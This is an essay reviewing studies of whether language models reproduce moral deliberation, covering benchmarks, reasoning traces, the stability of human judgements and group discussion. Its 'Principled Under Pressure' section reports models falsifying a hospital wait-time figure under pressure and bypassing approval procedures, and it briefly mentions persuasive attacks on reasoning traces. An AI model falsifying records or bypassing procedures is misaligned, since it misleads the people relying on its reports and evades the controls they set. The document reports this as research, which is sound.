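A low score can also have causes other than poor reasoning. For many commercial models, outsiders see only a summary of the reasoning trace. Gemini 2.5 Pro's visible traces satisfied 26.9% of the criteria on relating considerations, the lowest share of the 14 models. Yet when Zhu and Lazar applied the experts' criteria to final answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first out of 13 models. Philosophers also scored well below the maximum. Chiu and colleagues asked two groups of experts to write high-quality reasoning on 30 of the dilemmas, in about 500 words, and the groups averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1. The two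 groups argued for opposite conclusions, so their similar scores suggest that the criteria do not favour one side.

### Are the models bad at this, or is the test?

Zhu and Lazar argue that the benchmark underrates models. An essay on a dilemma never includes every relevant point, so they asked models to write criteria, as the philosophers had done. On 100 dilemmas, the criteria from three leading models covered 83.6% to 89.0% of the philosophers' points, weighted by importance, while the same models' essays scored 68 to 72%. The models' lists also contained many points the philosophers left out. Most of these concerned practical wisdom or admitting uncertainty, such as separating facts from assumptions. The philosophers more often contributed general duties and rights.

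Zhu and Lazar also criticized the experts' criteria. Under the benchmark's instructions, a criterion should describe what most good answers would include, without requiring one particular line of argument. GPT-5.4 classified 44% of the criteria as breaking this rule and proposed new wording, which another model checked. With the new wording, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

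This jump is hard to interpret because the rewriting may have removed either unfair demands or the specific demands that made the test difficult. Gemma 3 4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, scored 89.0 after the rewriting, and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. Their scores were also close before it, at 69.7 and 70.2, so the original criteria did not separate them either. Either small models already reason about dilemmas nearly as well as large ones, or both versions of the test mostly measure whether an answer mentions the expected points.

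The list-writing results are similarly limited, because they are good evidence that models can name the considerations in a case but weak evidence that models can use them. Zhu and Lazar accept that writing criteria shows what a model knows, and that organising that knowledge into a sound argument is a further ability. They also say their results do not settle whether a model judges for the right sort of reasons.

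A model in either study also starts from a case that somebody has prepared. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers that test the moral competence of language models and found that nearly all of them used prepared cases. They compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and then grading it on the last 1%. Only three of the papers tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information. A 195-word dilemma about Helen would mention the stove because its writer already knew that it mattered, whereas Helen had to notice this herself among everything else that happened in March.

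Snoswell and colleagues also propose that we stop judging models by whether they match people's verdicts, since reasonable people disagree about most complex moral questions. They would instead ask whether a model is reasonable in the way we expect people to be. Its verdicts should fall within an acceptable range, it should justify them with adequate reasons and treat similar cases alike, and its mistakes should be understandable. This standard suits deliberation much better than agreement with labels does. A model could side with Paul or with Anna, provided it could defend the choice and stick to it in the next family's case.

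### Changing the verdict when the context changes

People who deliberate respond to new considerations. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested whether details that shift people's moral verdicts also shift those of 22 models. They started from 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule. In one, a gang holds hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. Variations state the harm that breaking the rule would prevent, describe the victims' suffering vividly, or replace strangers with the reader's family.

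Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. A survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas found shifts of a similar size. People moved most when the victims were close to them (12.2 points), less when the suffering was vivid (10.5) and least when the consequences were stated (8.3). Stated consequences had the largest effect on most models. A model that agreed with people on the original dilemmas did not necessarily move as they did when the details changed.

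Someone who thinks that a stranger's life matters as much as a relative's could say that the models responded better than the people did. But the result is discouraging if the aim is to capture people's deliberation, because it suggests that the models weigh the same considerations differently than people do.

It also provides little support for reasoning traces. Sauter and Schirmer switched reasoning off in their main runs to compare models fairly, and a check with reasoning on found only marginal differences. Much of a model's response to context seems to be in place before it writes any reasoning.

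### What happens inside a trace

A model might also change its moral standpoint partway through a trace. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had three models work through 1,200 short scenarios in four steps: identify the issue, consider intentions and context, evaluate from several perspectives, and reach a judgement. For each step, another model divided 100 points among five ethical theories according to how much the step relied on each. The theory with the most points changed between consecutive steps about 56% of the time and stayed the same throughout in about 17% of traces.

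A person who thinks about duties, then consequences, then character may be deliberating well or rambling. Huang and colleagues have some evidence that models that switch theories like this are deliberating well. When six OpenAI models reasoned step by step and could use any theory, they matched the benchmarks' labels 60.8% of the time, compared with 53.4% when the prompt held them to one theory. But unstable reasoning traces were 1.29 times more susceptible to persuasive attacks, as one would expect if some of the switching is drift.

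Many of the switches may be small, because a modest change of emphasis could count as one. The leading theory most often had about 35 points, and an even split would give each theory 20. The prompt also told the models to consider several perspectives at the third step, where all three leaned towards consequences.

It is unclear whether the models had good reasons for switching. An automated measure of how well each trace justified its switches averaged only 0.19 out of 1. The measure gives a score of 1 to any trace without a switch, and 17.7% of the traces from one of the models, Llama-3.3-70B, had none. Its remaining traces must therefore have averaged about 0.02. But human annotators who looked at a sample of switches found the switch logically justified in 94.4% of their judgements. The measure and the annotators are unlikely to both be right, so the finding that most switches lack a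 justification needs better evidence.

### Does reasoning change what a model does?

None of this shows that a trace affects the answer, but an experiment in *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) comes closer. It compared what small, openly available models judge to be right with what they do when a scenario puts them under pressure. In one scenario, Dana works in a hospital office and has to record the average emergency room wait. The true figure is 38 minutes, but a figure below 30 would earn a bonus that pays for three jobs, including hers.

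The model OLMo-3-7B chose the honest figure when asked what Dana should do, but when it was put in Dana's place and asked for only the letter of an option, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs. Across scenarios screened on the model's own actions, it took an action it had judged wrong about one time in five.

Reblitz-Richardson then had two models write up to a few hundred words about what was at stake before acting. For comparison, the same models restated the situation within the same word limit, without moral evaluation. Reasoning about the stakes lowered the probability of the wrong action by 35 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B and by 7.7 points in OLMo-3, which usually ran out of space before finishing.

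In the notation above, p(j | s, r) differs between these two kinds of text, so the trace affects these models' answers. However, some of the effect needs little deliberation. In OLMo-3, a single sentence naming the moral norm at stake produced about a third of it. The model had also written out its reasoning before judging Dana's case but not before acting in it, and this difference may explain part of the original gap. When OLMo-3 also had to judge without reasoning, pressure still widened the gap, but by only 1.8 points across the full set of scenarios.

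In nearly all these scenarios, following the stated rule was also the less harmful choice. Reblitz-Richardson therefore built 264 more in which following a written approval procedure lets someone absent suffer a serious loss, while openly bypassing it prevents the loss. Reasoning still made models less likely to bypass the procedure. GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, bypassed it in 140 of 258 scenarios without reasoning and in 65 with it. Reblitz-Richardson personally answered ten of the scenarios and chose to bypass the procedure in nine.

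The effect was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, which mostly switched to contacting the approver, a defensible choice even though it came too late to prevent the loss. The models are small, so larger ones may behave differently, and the 264 scenarios all have the same structure. Still, two of the three models reasoned their way towards the rule even when it protected nobody, which a high score for reasoning could hide. Helen also started with a rule, that she must keep her promise, but her reasoning led her to ask what the promise was for.

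### A design for pluralist deliberation

*Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (Yaacov, 2025) proposes a system centred on this kind of rethinking. Yaacov objects to systems that learn fixed weights for moral considerations, because deliberation can change how someone understands the situation, and the old weights then no longer apply. The proposal is a "conceptual sketch", and nobody has built or tested it.

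The system would consist of language models with two layers of moral content. A universal layer sets a moral threshold that excludes certain arguments from the deliberation. The system would learn this threshold from philosophical writing on ethics and from cases in which a respectable principle leads to an indefensible conclusion, such as killing one patient to give organs to five. A local layer then adds a community's priorities, provided they stay within the threshold, and learns how much weight its members give them.

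The system first draws up a "moral map" of the people affected by a case and what is at stake for each. It then looks for an option that satisfies everyone. For example, if one patient wants a breeze and another feels the cold, a robot nurse can place a quiet fan by the first patient's bed instead of opening the window. If there is no such option, the system looks for a compromise or a way to compensate whoever loses out. Throughout, it asks questions that add to the map. It weighs the reasons and chooses only if all this fails, and the losing side may still be owed an apology.

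Helen's family did much of this too. Paul tried to remove the conflict by offering to pay for a night carer, and the smaller home ten minutes away was a compromise that nobody had considered in January.

The threshold is more troubling. Yaacov places refusing to sacrifice one person to save a million outside the bounds of morality, but some followers of Kant would defend that refusal. Whoever trains the threshold would settle the dispute before deliberation begins, and anyone who disagreed would have to raise their objections with the developers.

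Full deliberation is also slow, so Yaacov suggests using the deliberating model to train a faster one. The faster model might learn from the moral maps or directly from descriptions of situations. In the second case, its training would be much like Delphi's, but with a machine replacing the annotators. Yaacov also leaves open whether a system's moral reasoning can reliably control its behaviour. Reblitz-Richardson's results suggest that the reasoning can have some control but can also favour the wrong option.

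### Objections that also apply to people

A model might have given the same answer without the reasoning in its trace. Huang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models' written reasoning was often rationalisation after the fact. None of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed had checked for this. One way to check is to remove a reason and see whether the verdict changes. If a trace gives the burning pan as the decisive reason for moving Helen's father, a researcher can delete the pan from the description or from the trace. Reblitz-Richardson's comparison shows that the kind of reasoning matters, but it does not test individual reasons in this way.

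People also rationalise their decisions. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt has argued that quick emotional intuitions drive most moral judgement, and Sauter and Schirmer based their vivid descriptions of suffering on his work. If he is right, much of what people call moral reasoning would also fail the deletion test. For example, Helen might have cited her father's safety in April when she really wanted a full night's sleep.

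The comparison supports the case for models less than it first seems to. Snoswell and colleagues point out that a justification is valuable only if the speaker would treat the same consideration as binding in similar cases. Anna can hold Helen to what Helen said last week, and Helen may come to act on a reason that began as an excuse. A model can have such commitments only if it behaves consistently across conversations, and Snoswell and colleagues call the results on consistency so far discouraging.

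According to the imitation objection, the reasoning is good but is not the model's own. Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues (2026) call this the facsimile problem in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, and treat it as one of three central challenges for the field. Their concern is partly practical. According to UAB, co-author Joshua May's university, they think proof of competence "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". A model that had only learned what good moral advice sounds like could do well on familiar dilemmas but fail badly when a hospital asked it to allocate organs.

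Put this way, the objection can be tested. A model that only imitates moral reasoning should make mistakes when a case sounds familiar but differs in some decisive respect, and when irrelevant details make it sound like a different case. Haas and colleagues therefore want tests that try to disprove a model's apparent competence as well as tests that confirm it. The results so far are mixed. Zhu and Lazar report a study by Shaw and colleagues in which incidental emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. Zhu and Lazar also report that Kilov and colleagues found that models reasoned at a human level or better under favourable conditions.

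Some critics would say that a model did not understand even if it passed every such test. That claim is hard to apply consistently to people, because we can judge a friend's understanding only by what she says and does. Many people also repeat moral arguments they have never examined. They usually differ from models in that a friend can press them on an argument until they understand it or drop it.

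The last objection is that the model does not live with the decision after the conversation ends. It will not visit Helen's father in the new home or discover in September that the advice was bad, and the conversation ordinarily leaves its parameters unchanged. For Dewey, who thought that no decision is final, this would be a serious loss.

Developers can reduce the loss by letting a model store notes from earlier conversations or by using those conversations in later training. Much human deliberation also has this feature. Jurors argue for days about a stranger's future, then go home and may never learn how it turned out. Helen's father says one afternoon that he does not want to be a burden, and by the next day he has forgotten the discussion, but he still deliberated. Lasting change is therefore unnecessary for deliberating on a single occasion, but the longer process in which Helen revised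 her idea of what she owed him depends on it, and a model that starts afresh each time cannot go through that process on its own.

### What this evidence says about capture

These studies mainly bear on the third sense of "capture" in the opening table, reproducing reasoning and revision. Models can name most of the considerations that philosophers list, they change their verdicts when relevant details change, and in at least two small models, reasoning about the stakes changes the action that follows. Researchers could not have shown any of this with a model that only returned labels.

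The same row of the table also lists two requirements, a comparison with how people's minds change over time and a check that the stated reasons drive the output. No study here makes that comparison. Sauter and Schirmer come nearest, but each person in their survey saw only one version of a dilemma, so the survey could not measure changes of mind. Only Reblitz-Richardson's experiment checks whether the stated reasons drive the output, and it does so coarsely.

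Revising an answer when challenged is also ambiguous evidence of deliberation. If Helen objects and the model changes its recommendation, it may be responding to a better argument or merely to her displeasure. A fair test would give the model a good objection and an equally insistent bad one, and count how often it changed its recommendation after each.

These studies give little support to the claim that models capture deliberation in the first two senses. Sauter and Schirmer's results suggest that a model can match people's usual verdict and still misjudge what would change their minds, and none of these studies tested whether a reasoning model can estimate how a population divides. The studies also provide little evidence about whether models can take part in deliberation, because the models wrote for graders, nobody had a decision of their own to make, and there was no one like Anna or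 Paul to reply.

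## Whether one answer represents what a person thinks

Moral datasets rarely record how often people change their verdicts, and without that record a model's changes of verdict can't be compared with people's. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) observes that researchers who survey moral preferences for AI almost always ask each person each question only once. A single answer fairly represents a person's view if her judgements are stable. But if she would answer differently next week, to another wording, or after an hour's thought, a model that predicts her label perfectly has matched only the answer she gave on one occasion.

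### Asking the same question again

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save several others. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"). Six to eight days later, they answered the same dilemmas again, with only the characters' names changed.

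About half of the ratings (49%) changed. Many of the changes were small, but 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the other way, and these changed by 3.56 points on average. Crossing the midpoint was least common (8%) for a dilemma about a surgeon who could kill a healthy patient for organs, and most common (20%) for one about diverting poisonous gas from a room with five workers to a room with one. Just over half of the participants crossed the midpoint on at least one dilemma.

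The evidence so far suggests that sacrificial dilemmas don't produce unusually unstable answers, even though philosophers design them to be hard. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) found that answers to these dilemmas were about as stable as answers to the items on two standard moral questionnaires.

Boerstler and colleagues repeated their questions many more times. Participants chose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. They judged 60 pairs of patients per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their details shuffled. The larger of the two studies recruited 82 people, of whom 52 answered enough questions for the analysis. They saw each of the six pairs up to twenty times.

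Three of the six pairs had an obvious answer, and participants gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time. The other three were contested. In one of these, patient A was underweight, had waited five years, had one elderly dependant and would gain 10 years of life. Patient B was obese, had waited three years, had no dependants and would gain 20 years. Participants chose patient A 52.9% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues measure a participant's stability as the percentage of times she made her more frequent choice, so it cannot fall below 50%. Average stability was 86.4% for this pair, and 85.8% and 87.9% for the other two. Only five of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

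A person who makes her usual choice with probability s will give two different answers on two occasions with probability

2s(1 − s)

At 80% stability, two answers from the same person would differ 32% of the time. After allowing for the spread between participants, the published figures imply that a person asked twice about patients A and B would give different answers about 19% of the time, compared with about 50% for two different people. One label on a contested case therefore tells us a good deal about the person who gave it, but some of the apparent disagreement between annotators arises because the same person's answers vary from one occasion to the next.

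Another of their analyses seems to show much less self-agreement, but probably in part because the models had little data. They trained a separate model on each session of each participant, using only about 60 answers per model, and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person made the same prediction for 79.6% of pairs. Models of two different people did so for 73.4%, but these were trained on all of each person's sessions, so the gap between the figures probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers. Boerstler and colleagues also trained single-session models on an imaginary participant who always followed one fixed set of rules, and even those models made the same prediction for only 88.6% of pairs. The shortage of data therefore probably explains more than half of the shortfall from perfect agreement,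 leaving about nine points for real inconsistency.

The participants had no stake in the outcome, and the people who kept returning for ten sessions were probably more careful than those who dropped out. Neither study covers the everyday situations that fill the Norm Bank. Many of those situations, such as helping a friend, presumably resemble the obvious kidney choices, so one label each may be enough. But people mostly want advice about contested cases, where a single label is least reliable.

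### Changing the form of the question

In *Virtual Morality*, Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016) compared reading the footbridge dilemma with acting it out. Half of their 40 participants read a description. The other half wore a headset and stood on a virtual bridge behind a large man, while a trolley approached and five people on the track shouted for help. These participants had ten seconds to push the man with a joystick or do nothing.

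Among the readers, 20% called pushing morally acceptable and 10% said they would do it, but 70% of participants on the virtual bridge pushed. The first participants were mostly female psychology students, so Francis and colleagues repeated the experiment with 60 members of the public. This time, 10% of the readers said they would push, and 63.3% of those on the virtual bridge did. To check whether holding a joystick makes people more willing to push, the researchers had another group answer written dilemmas with one and found no effect.

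Later experiments have found gaps of very different sizes. In the studies that Pucci and Gagliardi (2025) review in *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, the share of people who sacrificed one person to save several was between about 5 and more than 60 percentage points higher in virtual reality than in text. The gap depends on the dilemma and the set-up, so Francis and colleagues' 50 points can't serve as a general correction for written labels.

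Francis and colleagues also put different people in the two conditions, so their result can't show how many individuals would have answered differently. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that this is a general weakness of research on framing, the effect of how a question is presented. Pucci and Gagliardi's review includes one experiment without this weakness, in which 40 people faced the trolley dilemma in both virtual reality and text. In virtual reality 95% diverted the trolley, compared with 76% in text, so at least 19% must have given two different answers.

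It is less clear that they contradicted themselves. Someone can push the man and still think that pushing him is wrong. A person in the virtual scene also sees and hears five frightened people, and she might reasonably think this gives her a better grasp of what is at stake. The readers who said they would not push may have been wrong about themselves, or they may have correctly predicted what they would do on reflection but not what they would do in ten seconds with people screaming.

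*Moral preference reversals* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues) showed, in six studies with 719 participants, that which of two acts people treat as morally better can depend on how researchers ask them to evaluate the acts. A dataset that uses only one method would not show this.

### What people say they do while deciding

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 people in the United States to study how they decide who should receive a kidney. Each participant said which facts about patients mattered, then made three choices and explained them. The researchers took two of the choices from the earlier kidney research because people had often changed their answers to them.

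Half of the participants used thresholds or something similar. One considered only whether a patient had dependants, not how many, reasoning that the suffering is enormous whether one child loses a parent or two do. Another looked first at the years of life each patient would gain and considered dependants only if the numbers of years were close. Several participants ignored waiting time when two patients had waited for nearly the same time.

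Researchers who model such choices often give each patient a score

Σᵢ βᵢxᵢ

where xᵢ is a fact about the patient, such as the number of dependants, and βᵢ is the weight the person gives it. The patient with the higher score gets the kidney. This formula makes the second dependant count for exactly as much as the first, and it gives waiting time the same weight per year whatever else is true of the patients. It therefore cannot describe the person who asks only whether there are any dependants. Many participants nevertheless said that adding up weighted features was the closest description of what they did, though they could say only which features mattered more, and not by how much.

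A model like Delphi is not limited to weighted sums and could learn thresholds from enough examples. Keswani and colleagues also found that four of the 20 participants, while explaining themselves, changed their minds about whether a fact mattered, which is harder for any model trained only on choices to capture. One participant had said that a patient's working hours after the transplant should not count, but began to use them when comparing two specific patients, after noticing that the hours might indicate quality of life. Six participants lacked confidence in some of their decisions, and several said that more information about the patients might change their decisions.

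A survey would have recorded three choices from each of these people, but not the revision or the doubt. Keswani and colleagues suggest adding short interviews to surveys. This would help, but interviews can also change people's views, and asking for reasons may have caused some of the changes here. The interviews are good evidence that people can revise a moral view by thinking aloud, but they can't show how often people do so unprompted.

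### Three causes of a changed answer

A person's second answer can differ from her first because she wasn't paying attention, because the wording or the setting pushed her another way, or because she changed her mind. A simple sketch separates these. Suppose she chooses option A whenever

v + f + e > 0

Here v is how strongly her own reasons favour A over B, and she changes her mind only if v changes. The term f is the effect of the wording and the circumstances in which she answers, and e is a slip, such as misreading a number.

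When v is large, f and e rarely change the answer, which would explain the 99% stability on the obvious kidney choices. They matter much more when v is close to zero. Boerstler and colleagues tested this by using each participant's choices to estimate how much weight she gave each feature, and from that how different two patients were in her view. On the contested pairs, people were more stable when the difference between the patients was larger (a correlation of 0.43). Part of this correlation may come from the method, since the weights were estimated partly from the same unstable answers, but close calls are still the best-supported explanation in their data.

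They found little sign of inattention. They had already discarded every session in which a participant failed an attention check. Participants in the larger study also had to confirm each choice, and they went back and changed their answer less than 2% of the time. On the contested pairs, answers that differed from a participant's usual choice took longer than the others. In the choice between the underweight and obese patients, these answers took an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 seconds for the others.

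A study designed to separate the three causes would put the same question to the same people several times:

| Cause | Pattern in the answers | Should a model reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Inattention | The answer changes even when the same wording returns within minutes, and the person disowns one answer when she sees both | No |
| Framing | The answer follows the wording or setting, and changes back when the old one returns | Only if the model's job is to forecast responses to that wording or setting |
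| A change of mind | The new answer lasts across wordings and sessions, and the person can say what moved her | Yes, if the model is meant to represent her present view |

In a hypothetical study, 100 annotators judge a description. Four change their answer when they see it again ten minutes later in the same words, 12 when they see it in different words, and 15 when they see the original words after a month. If about four changes in each comparison are slips, the new wording accounts for roughly eight changes and the month for roughly 11. The researchers would then ask a third time. People who return to their first answer were probably responding to their mood or circumstances in one of the sessions, while people who keep the new answer and can explain it have probably changed their minds.

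Researchers have tried parts of this design on tasks outside ethics. *Consistency is key* (Abercrombie, Rieser and Hovy, 2023, cited in *Counting on Consensus*, 2026) proposes using annotators' agreement with their own earlier labels (intra-annotator agreement) to separate the sources of variation in labels. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators explained their labels on 500 items and later checked their own and each other's explanations, which exposed errors that had been mistaken for real differences of opinion. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) compares people's labels on the same texts before and after a long round of annotation, since annotating may change how they judge.

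Cross-entropy training makes none of these distinctions, so a model learns to predict the slips too. Collecting several answers to the same question from each annotator and taking the majority would help with slips. If someone picks patient A four times out of five, the majority of three answers will be A about 90% of the time. But if someone changes their mind after two answers, this method would keep the old view and treat the new answer as an error.

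Framing is the hardest of the three to handle, since someone has to decide which wordings are equivalent. "Breaking my promise to my father" and "moving my father somewhere safe" could both describe what Helen did in June. Each includes a relevant consideration that the other leaves out. An annotator who condemns the first and approves of the second may be easily swayed by wording, or she may be responding sensibly to two incomplete descriptions. Asking her again with both facts included would help to show which.

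Near-ties also need separate treatment. Boerstler and colleagues note that a participant who is indifferent between two patients can pick a different one each day without being inconsistent in her values. But the choice matters to the patients, so it is important for anyone relying on a model to know when a case is close. It would be better for the model to report this than to turn her near-tie into a firm verdict.

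### Does private reflection change anything?

Haidt's social intuitionist model, which holds that quick intuitions drive most moral judgement, supports using a single label because it implies that private reflection seldom overturns a first intuition. If that is right, an annotator's answer after five seconds is usually the one she would give after an hour, and little is lost by recording only the quick answer.

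Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's third session gives this some support. A week after the second session, 241 of their participants judged the same dilemmas again. Nearly half said they had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them outside the study between sessions, but only 16% said this had changed their minds. Those people accounted for less than a fifth of the answers that had crossed the midpoint between the first two sessions. People who scored higher on tests of open-mindedness and reflection did not consistently change their answers more often.

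Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also expected a change made for reasons to last. But between the second and third sessions, answers that had already crossed the midpoint had about five times the odds of crossing it as answers that had not. They take this as evidence that most changes had no reason behind them. However, only 12% of all answers crossed the midpoint in that interval. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that about a third of the earlier reversals were undone, so most of them probably lasted at least another week. A change that doesn't last can also have a reason. Helen had a reason for turning against the care home after her lunchtime visit, although she had changed her mind again by June, so persistence alone would not distinguish her from someone who answers at random.

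Experiments also give more direct evidence that reasons can change judgements. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite studies by Paxton and colleagues and by Schwitzgebel and colleagues in which some people changed a moral view after reading a strong argument against it. They also cite work by Horne and colleagues in which some people gave up a judgement once they saw that it conflicted with a principle they held. Haidt's claim is about private reflection, but in these experiments a researcher provided the prompt, so the results contradict a strong version of his view more than the cautious one. The four kidney participants who changed their minds are a better counterexample because they thought of the new consideration themselves, although an interviewer had asked them to explain themselves.

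These studies suggest that people can reason their way to a new verdict but don't often do so in an ordinary week, at least about trolley problems. The participants had little reason to, since none of them had to live with the answer. Helen, by contrast, had six months, a father in the next room and a promise to account for.

Even if Haidt is right about reflection, it doesn't follow that one label reliably records what a person thinks about a hard case. The people who crossed the midpoint without a reason had presumably followed their intuitions both times, and their intuitions differed. Helen would have labelled the move "it's okay" in both April and June, but for different reasons. A study that asked her only in those two months would have recorded her as stable.

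## Whether discussion changes judgements, and what models do to discussion

Helen did little of her thinking alone. Haidt's doubts are about private reflection, and he thinks other people's arguments can change a verdict. A complete record of what family members each think alone might therefore miss what they would think after talking to each other.

Critics and defenders of labels disagree about whether the labels a group's members gave separately are enough to compute the group's judgement after discussion. If they are, a dataset loses little by leaving the discussion out. The two sides also disagree about whether models that issue verdicts close off discussion, as Talat and colleagues fear, or give people more to discuss.

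### What three people agree on after two minutes

Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019), in *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, ran an experiment with two conference audiences. In Buenos Aires, 3,288 people judged four scenarios, one of them about ending a pregnancy after 20 weeks. In Vancouver, 582 people judged two. People first rated how acceptable an action was, from 0 to 10, and how confident they were. These first ratings were far apart, with between 34% and 56% of people choosing 0 or 10, depending on the scenario. Groups of three then discussed each scenario for up to two minutes and wrote down a shared rating if they could agree on one. Afterwards, the Buenos Aires audience rated every scenario again in private.

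The obvious forecast of a group's rating is the average of its members' ratings, perhaps with more weight for confident members. Neither version fitted the results. Navajas and colleagues estimated the weights in

group rating = w₁ × lowest + w₂ × middle + w₃ × highest

and found that w₂ was the largest, especially when the person in the middle was confident. Suppose Paul rates moving his father at 0, Helen at 7 and Anna at 8. The average is 5, but if the three of them agreed on a number, these results suggest it would be closer to Helen's 7.

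This finding gives some support to labels, because when three people give yes-or-no verdicts, the person in the middle always belongs to the majority, so a majority vote will often match the outcome of discussion. Yes-or-no verdicts are much less useful for predicting whether a group will agree at all. Agreement was more likely when the three ratings were close together or evenly spaced, when the middle person was confident, and when the others were not. A dataset would need graded ratings and a measure of confidence to capture this, and most moral datasets have neither.

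The private ratings in Buenos Aires show that knowing only that a group held a discussion does little to help forecast how its ratings will change. The group's average rating was more extreme after 41.1% of debates, more moderate after 42.5%, and equally extreme after the rest. Moves towards the middle were larger, averaging 1.49 points, compared with 1.11 for moves towards the extremes. Combining these figures gives a typical change of about 1.1 points in either direction, but a net change of only about 0.2 points towards the middle, because most of the movement cancels out.

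A group's starting ratings help to predict whether it becomes more extreme or more moderate. In a group with ratings of 0, 9 and 10, the middle person's rating is already more extreme than the average, so her influence pulls the group towards the extreme. Groups with evenly spaced ratings more often became more moderate. People also moved towards the member they most disagreed with. In groups that reached agreement, the starting rating at one extreme influenced the final private rating at the other with a weight of 0.33. The weight was close to zero in groups that failed to agree, and in artificial groups of people who had never spoken to each other.

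Two minutes of talk in a theatre is a limited sample of moral discussion, and the rating scale fixed the question in advance. Helen's family ended up with a plan that nobody had rated in January, so no weighting of their January ratings could have produced it.

People are not very good at predicting how a moral discussion will end either. In *Polarized Moral and Political Discussions*, Niella and Hodges (2020) had pairs of people try to agree on how wrong something was, and asked other people to imagine having such a conversation. The pairs agreed more often than the second group expected. The study is reported only in a short conference abstract, but the result fits Habermas's complaint that nobody can carry out other people's side of an argument in her own head.

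### Groups and the greater good

The direction of the shift looks more regular for some kinds of dilemma. *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups* (Keshmirian, 2021) describes an experiment in Munich with 73 people in 16 groups. In each of 16 scenarios, a character breaks a norm to benefit a larger number of people, for example by killing someone to prevent more deaths, lying to raise money for people in need, or keeping quiet about the infidelity of a friend's partner. Participants first rated the character's choice alone, from 1 to 7. They then discussed half of the scenarios in their groups, for up to three minutes each, and agreed on a rating for each one. Finally, they rated all 16 alone again.

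The final private ratings help distinguish three explanations. If people want to look principled in front of others, the group's ratings should fall. If they hear better arguments in discussion, both the group's ratings and the final private ratings should rise. If being in a group relieves the stress of approving something harmful, the group's ratings should rise while the private ratings stay where they were.

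The groups were more utilitarian than individuals, meaning they were more willing to approve of breaking a norm for the greater good. Marginal Revolution's *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (2021) reproduces the highlights of the published article by Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami. According to these highlights, groups felt less stress than individuals, and discussion did not change private judgements. People had therefore agreed to group verdicts that they did not necessarily hold.

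That pattern fits the stress explanation, but a later study suggests a different one. *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* (Rokosz, Białek and colleagues, 2025) uses a method explained in *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024), in which each dilemma appears in four versions. The benefits of acting are either larger or smaller than the harms, and a moral norm either forbids the action or requires it. The method measures sensitivity to consequences by how much people's answers change with the benefits, sensitivity to norms by how much they change with the norm, and preference for inaction by the tendency to do nothing in all four versions. Groups were more sensitive to consequences than individuals, but did not differ from them in sensitivity to norms or preference for inaction.

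These experiments also raise the question of whether a model of group judgement should predict the group's agreed verdict or its members' private ones. In Munich, the agreed verdict shifted but the private ones did not, so labels collected separately would have predicted what people thought after discussion better than what they agreed to. With only 16 groups, however, the experiment might have missed a small private change. In Buenos Aires, private views shifted too, at least in groups that reached agreement. For Helen's family, the agreed verdict matters most in June, when someone has to sign the forms, but the private ones matter for years afterwards.

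### Could a model learn the shift?

If discussion always shifted judgements in the same direction and by the same amount, the shift would be easy to model. For example, if discussion always raised the acceptability rating of breaking a norm by half a point, a developer could add half a point to the average of the separate ratings.

The direction of the shift varies. *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, a study of an "interdependent culture", found the reverse of the Munich result. Utilitarian judgements fell from 52.9% when people answered by intuition to 43.7% when they deliberated, and to 37.0% when they discussed the dilemmas in groups. A correction estimated in Munich would have pointed in the wrong direction there. The shift also depends on the type of question. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Ueshima and colleagues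 in which discussion systematically shifted people towards sharing out resources in favour of whoever was worst off, rather than towards the largest total benefit.

A model might still do reasonably well, but only if it had data on how people's ratings were spread, how confident people were, where they lived and what arguments they were likely to hear. Jansson, Eriksson and colleagues (2019) offer some support for including arguments. Their formal model of public opinion predicts that a moral position gains support faster the more closely it connects with arguments about harm and fairness. Two positions with identical labels today could therefore gain support at different rates, depending on the arguments people can make for them.

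Deliberative polls would be a better source of data than conference audiences. Their organisers survey a sample of the population, give participants information and time to discuss an issue in small groups, and then survey them again. A researcher could fit a model to the changes in some of these polls and test it on others. The model would have to predict more than the average change, since an average can hide large movements in opposite directions, as it did in Buenos Aires.

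In short discussions of a fixed question, the middle view among the members predicts much of the group's judgement, so the claim that nobody can compute that judgement from separate labels is too strong there. The claim is much more plausible when people change the question as they talk.

### When the discussants are copies of one model

Discussions among people are expensive to record, so researchers may want to simulate them with language models. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues compared how six language models judged moral dilemmas alone and in groups. Each group contained two or three copies of one model, which exchanged messages for six rounds and were told to work towards a shared judgement. Each copy rated the action in a dilemma from 1 to 7 and reflected privately at the end.

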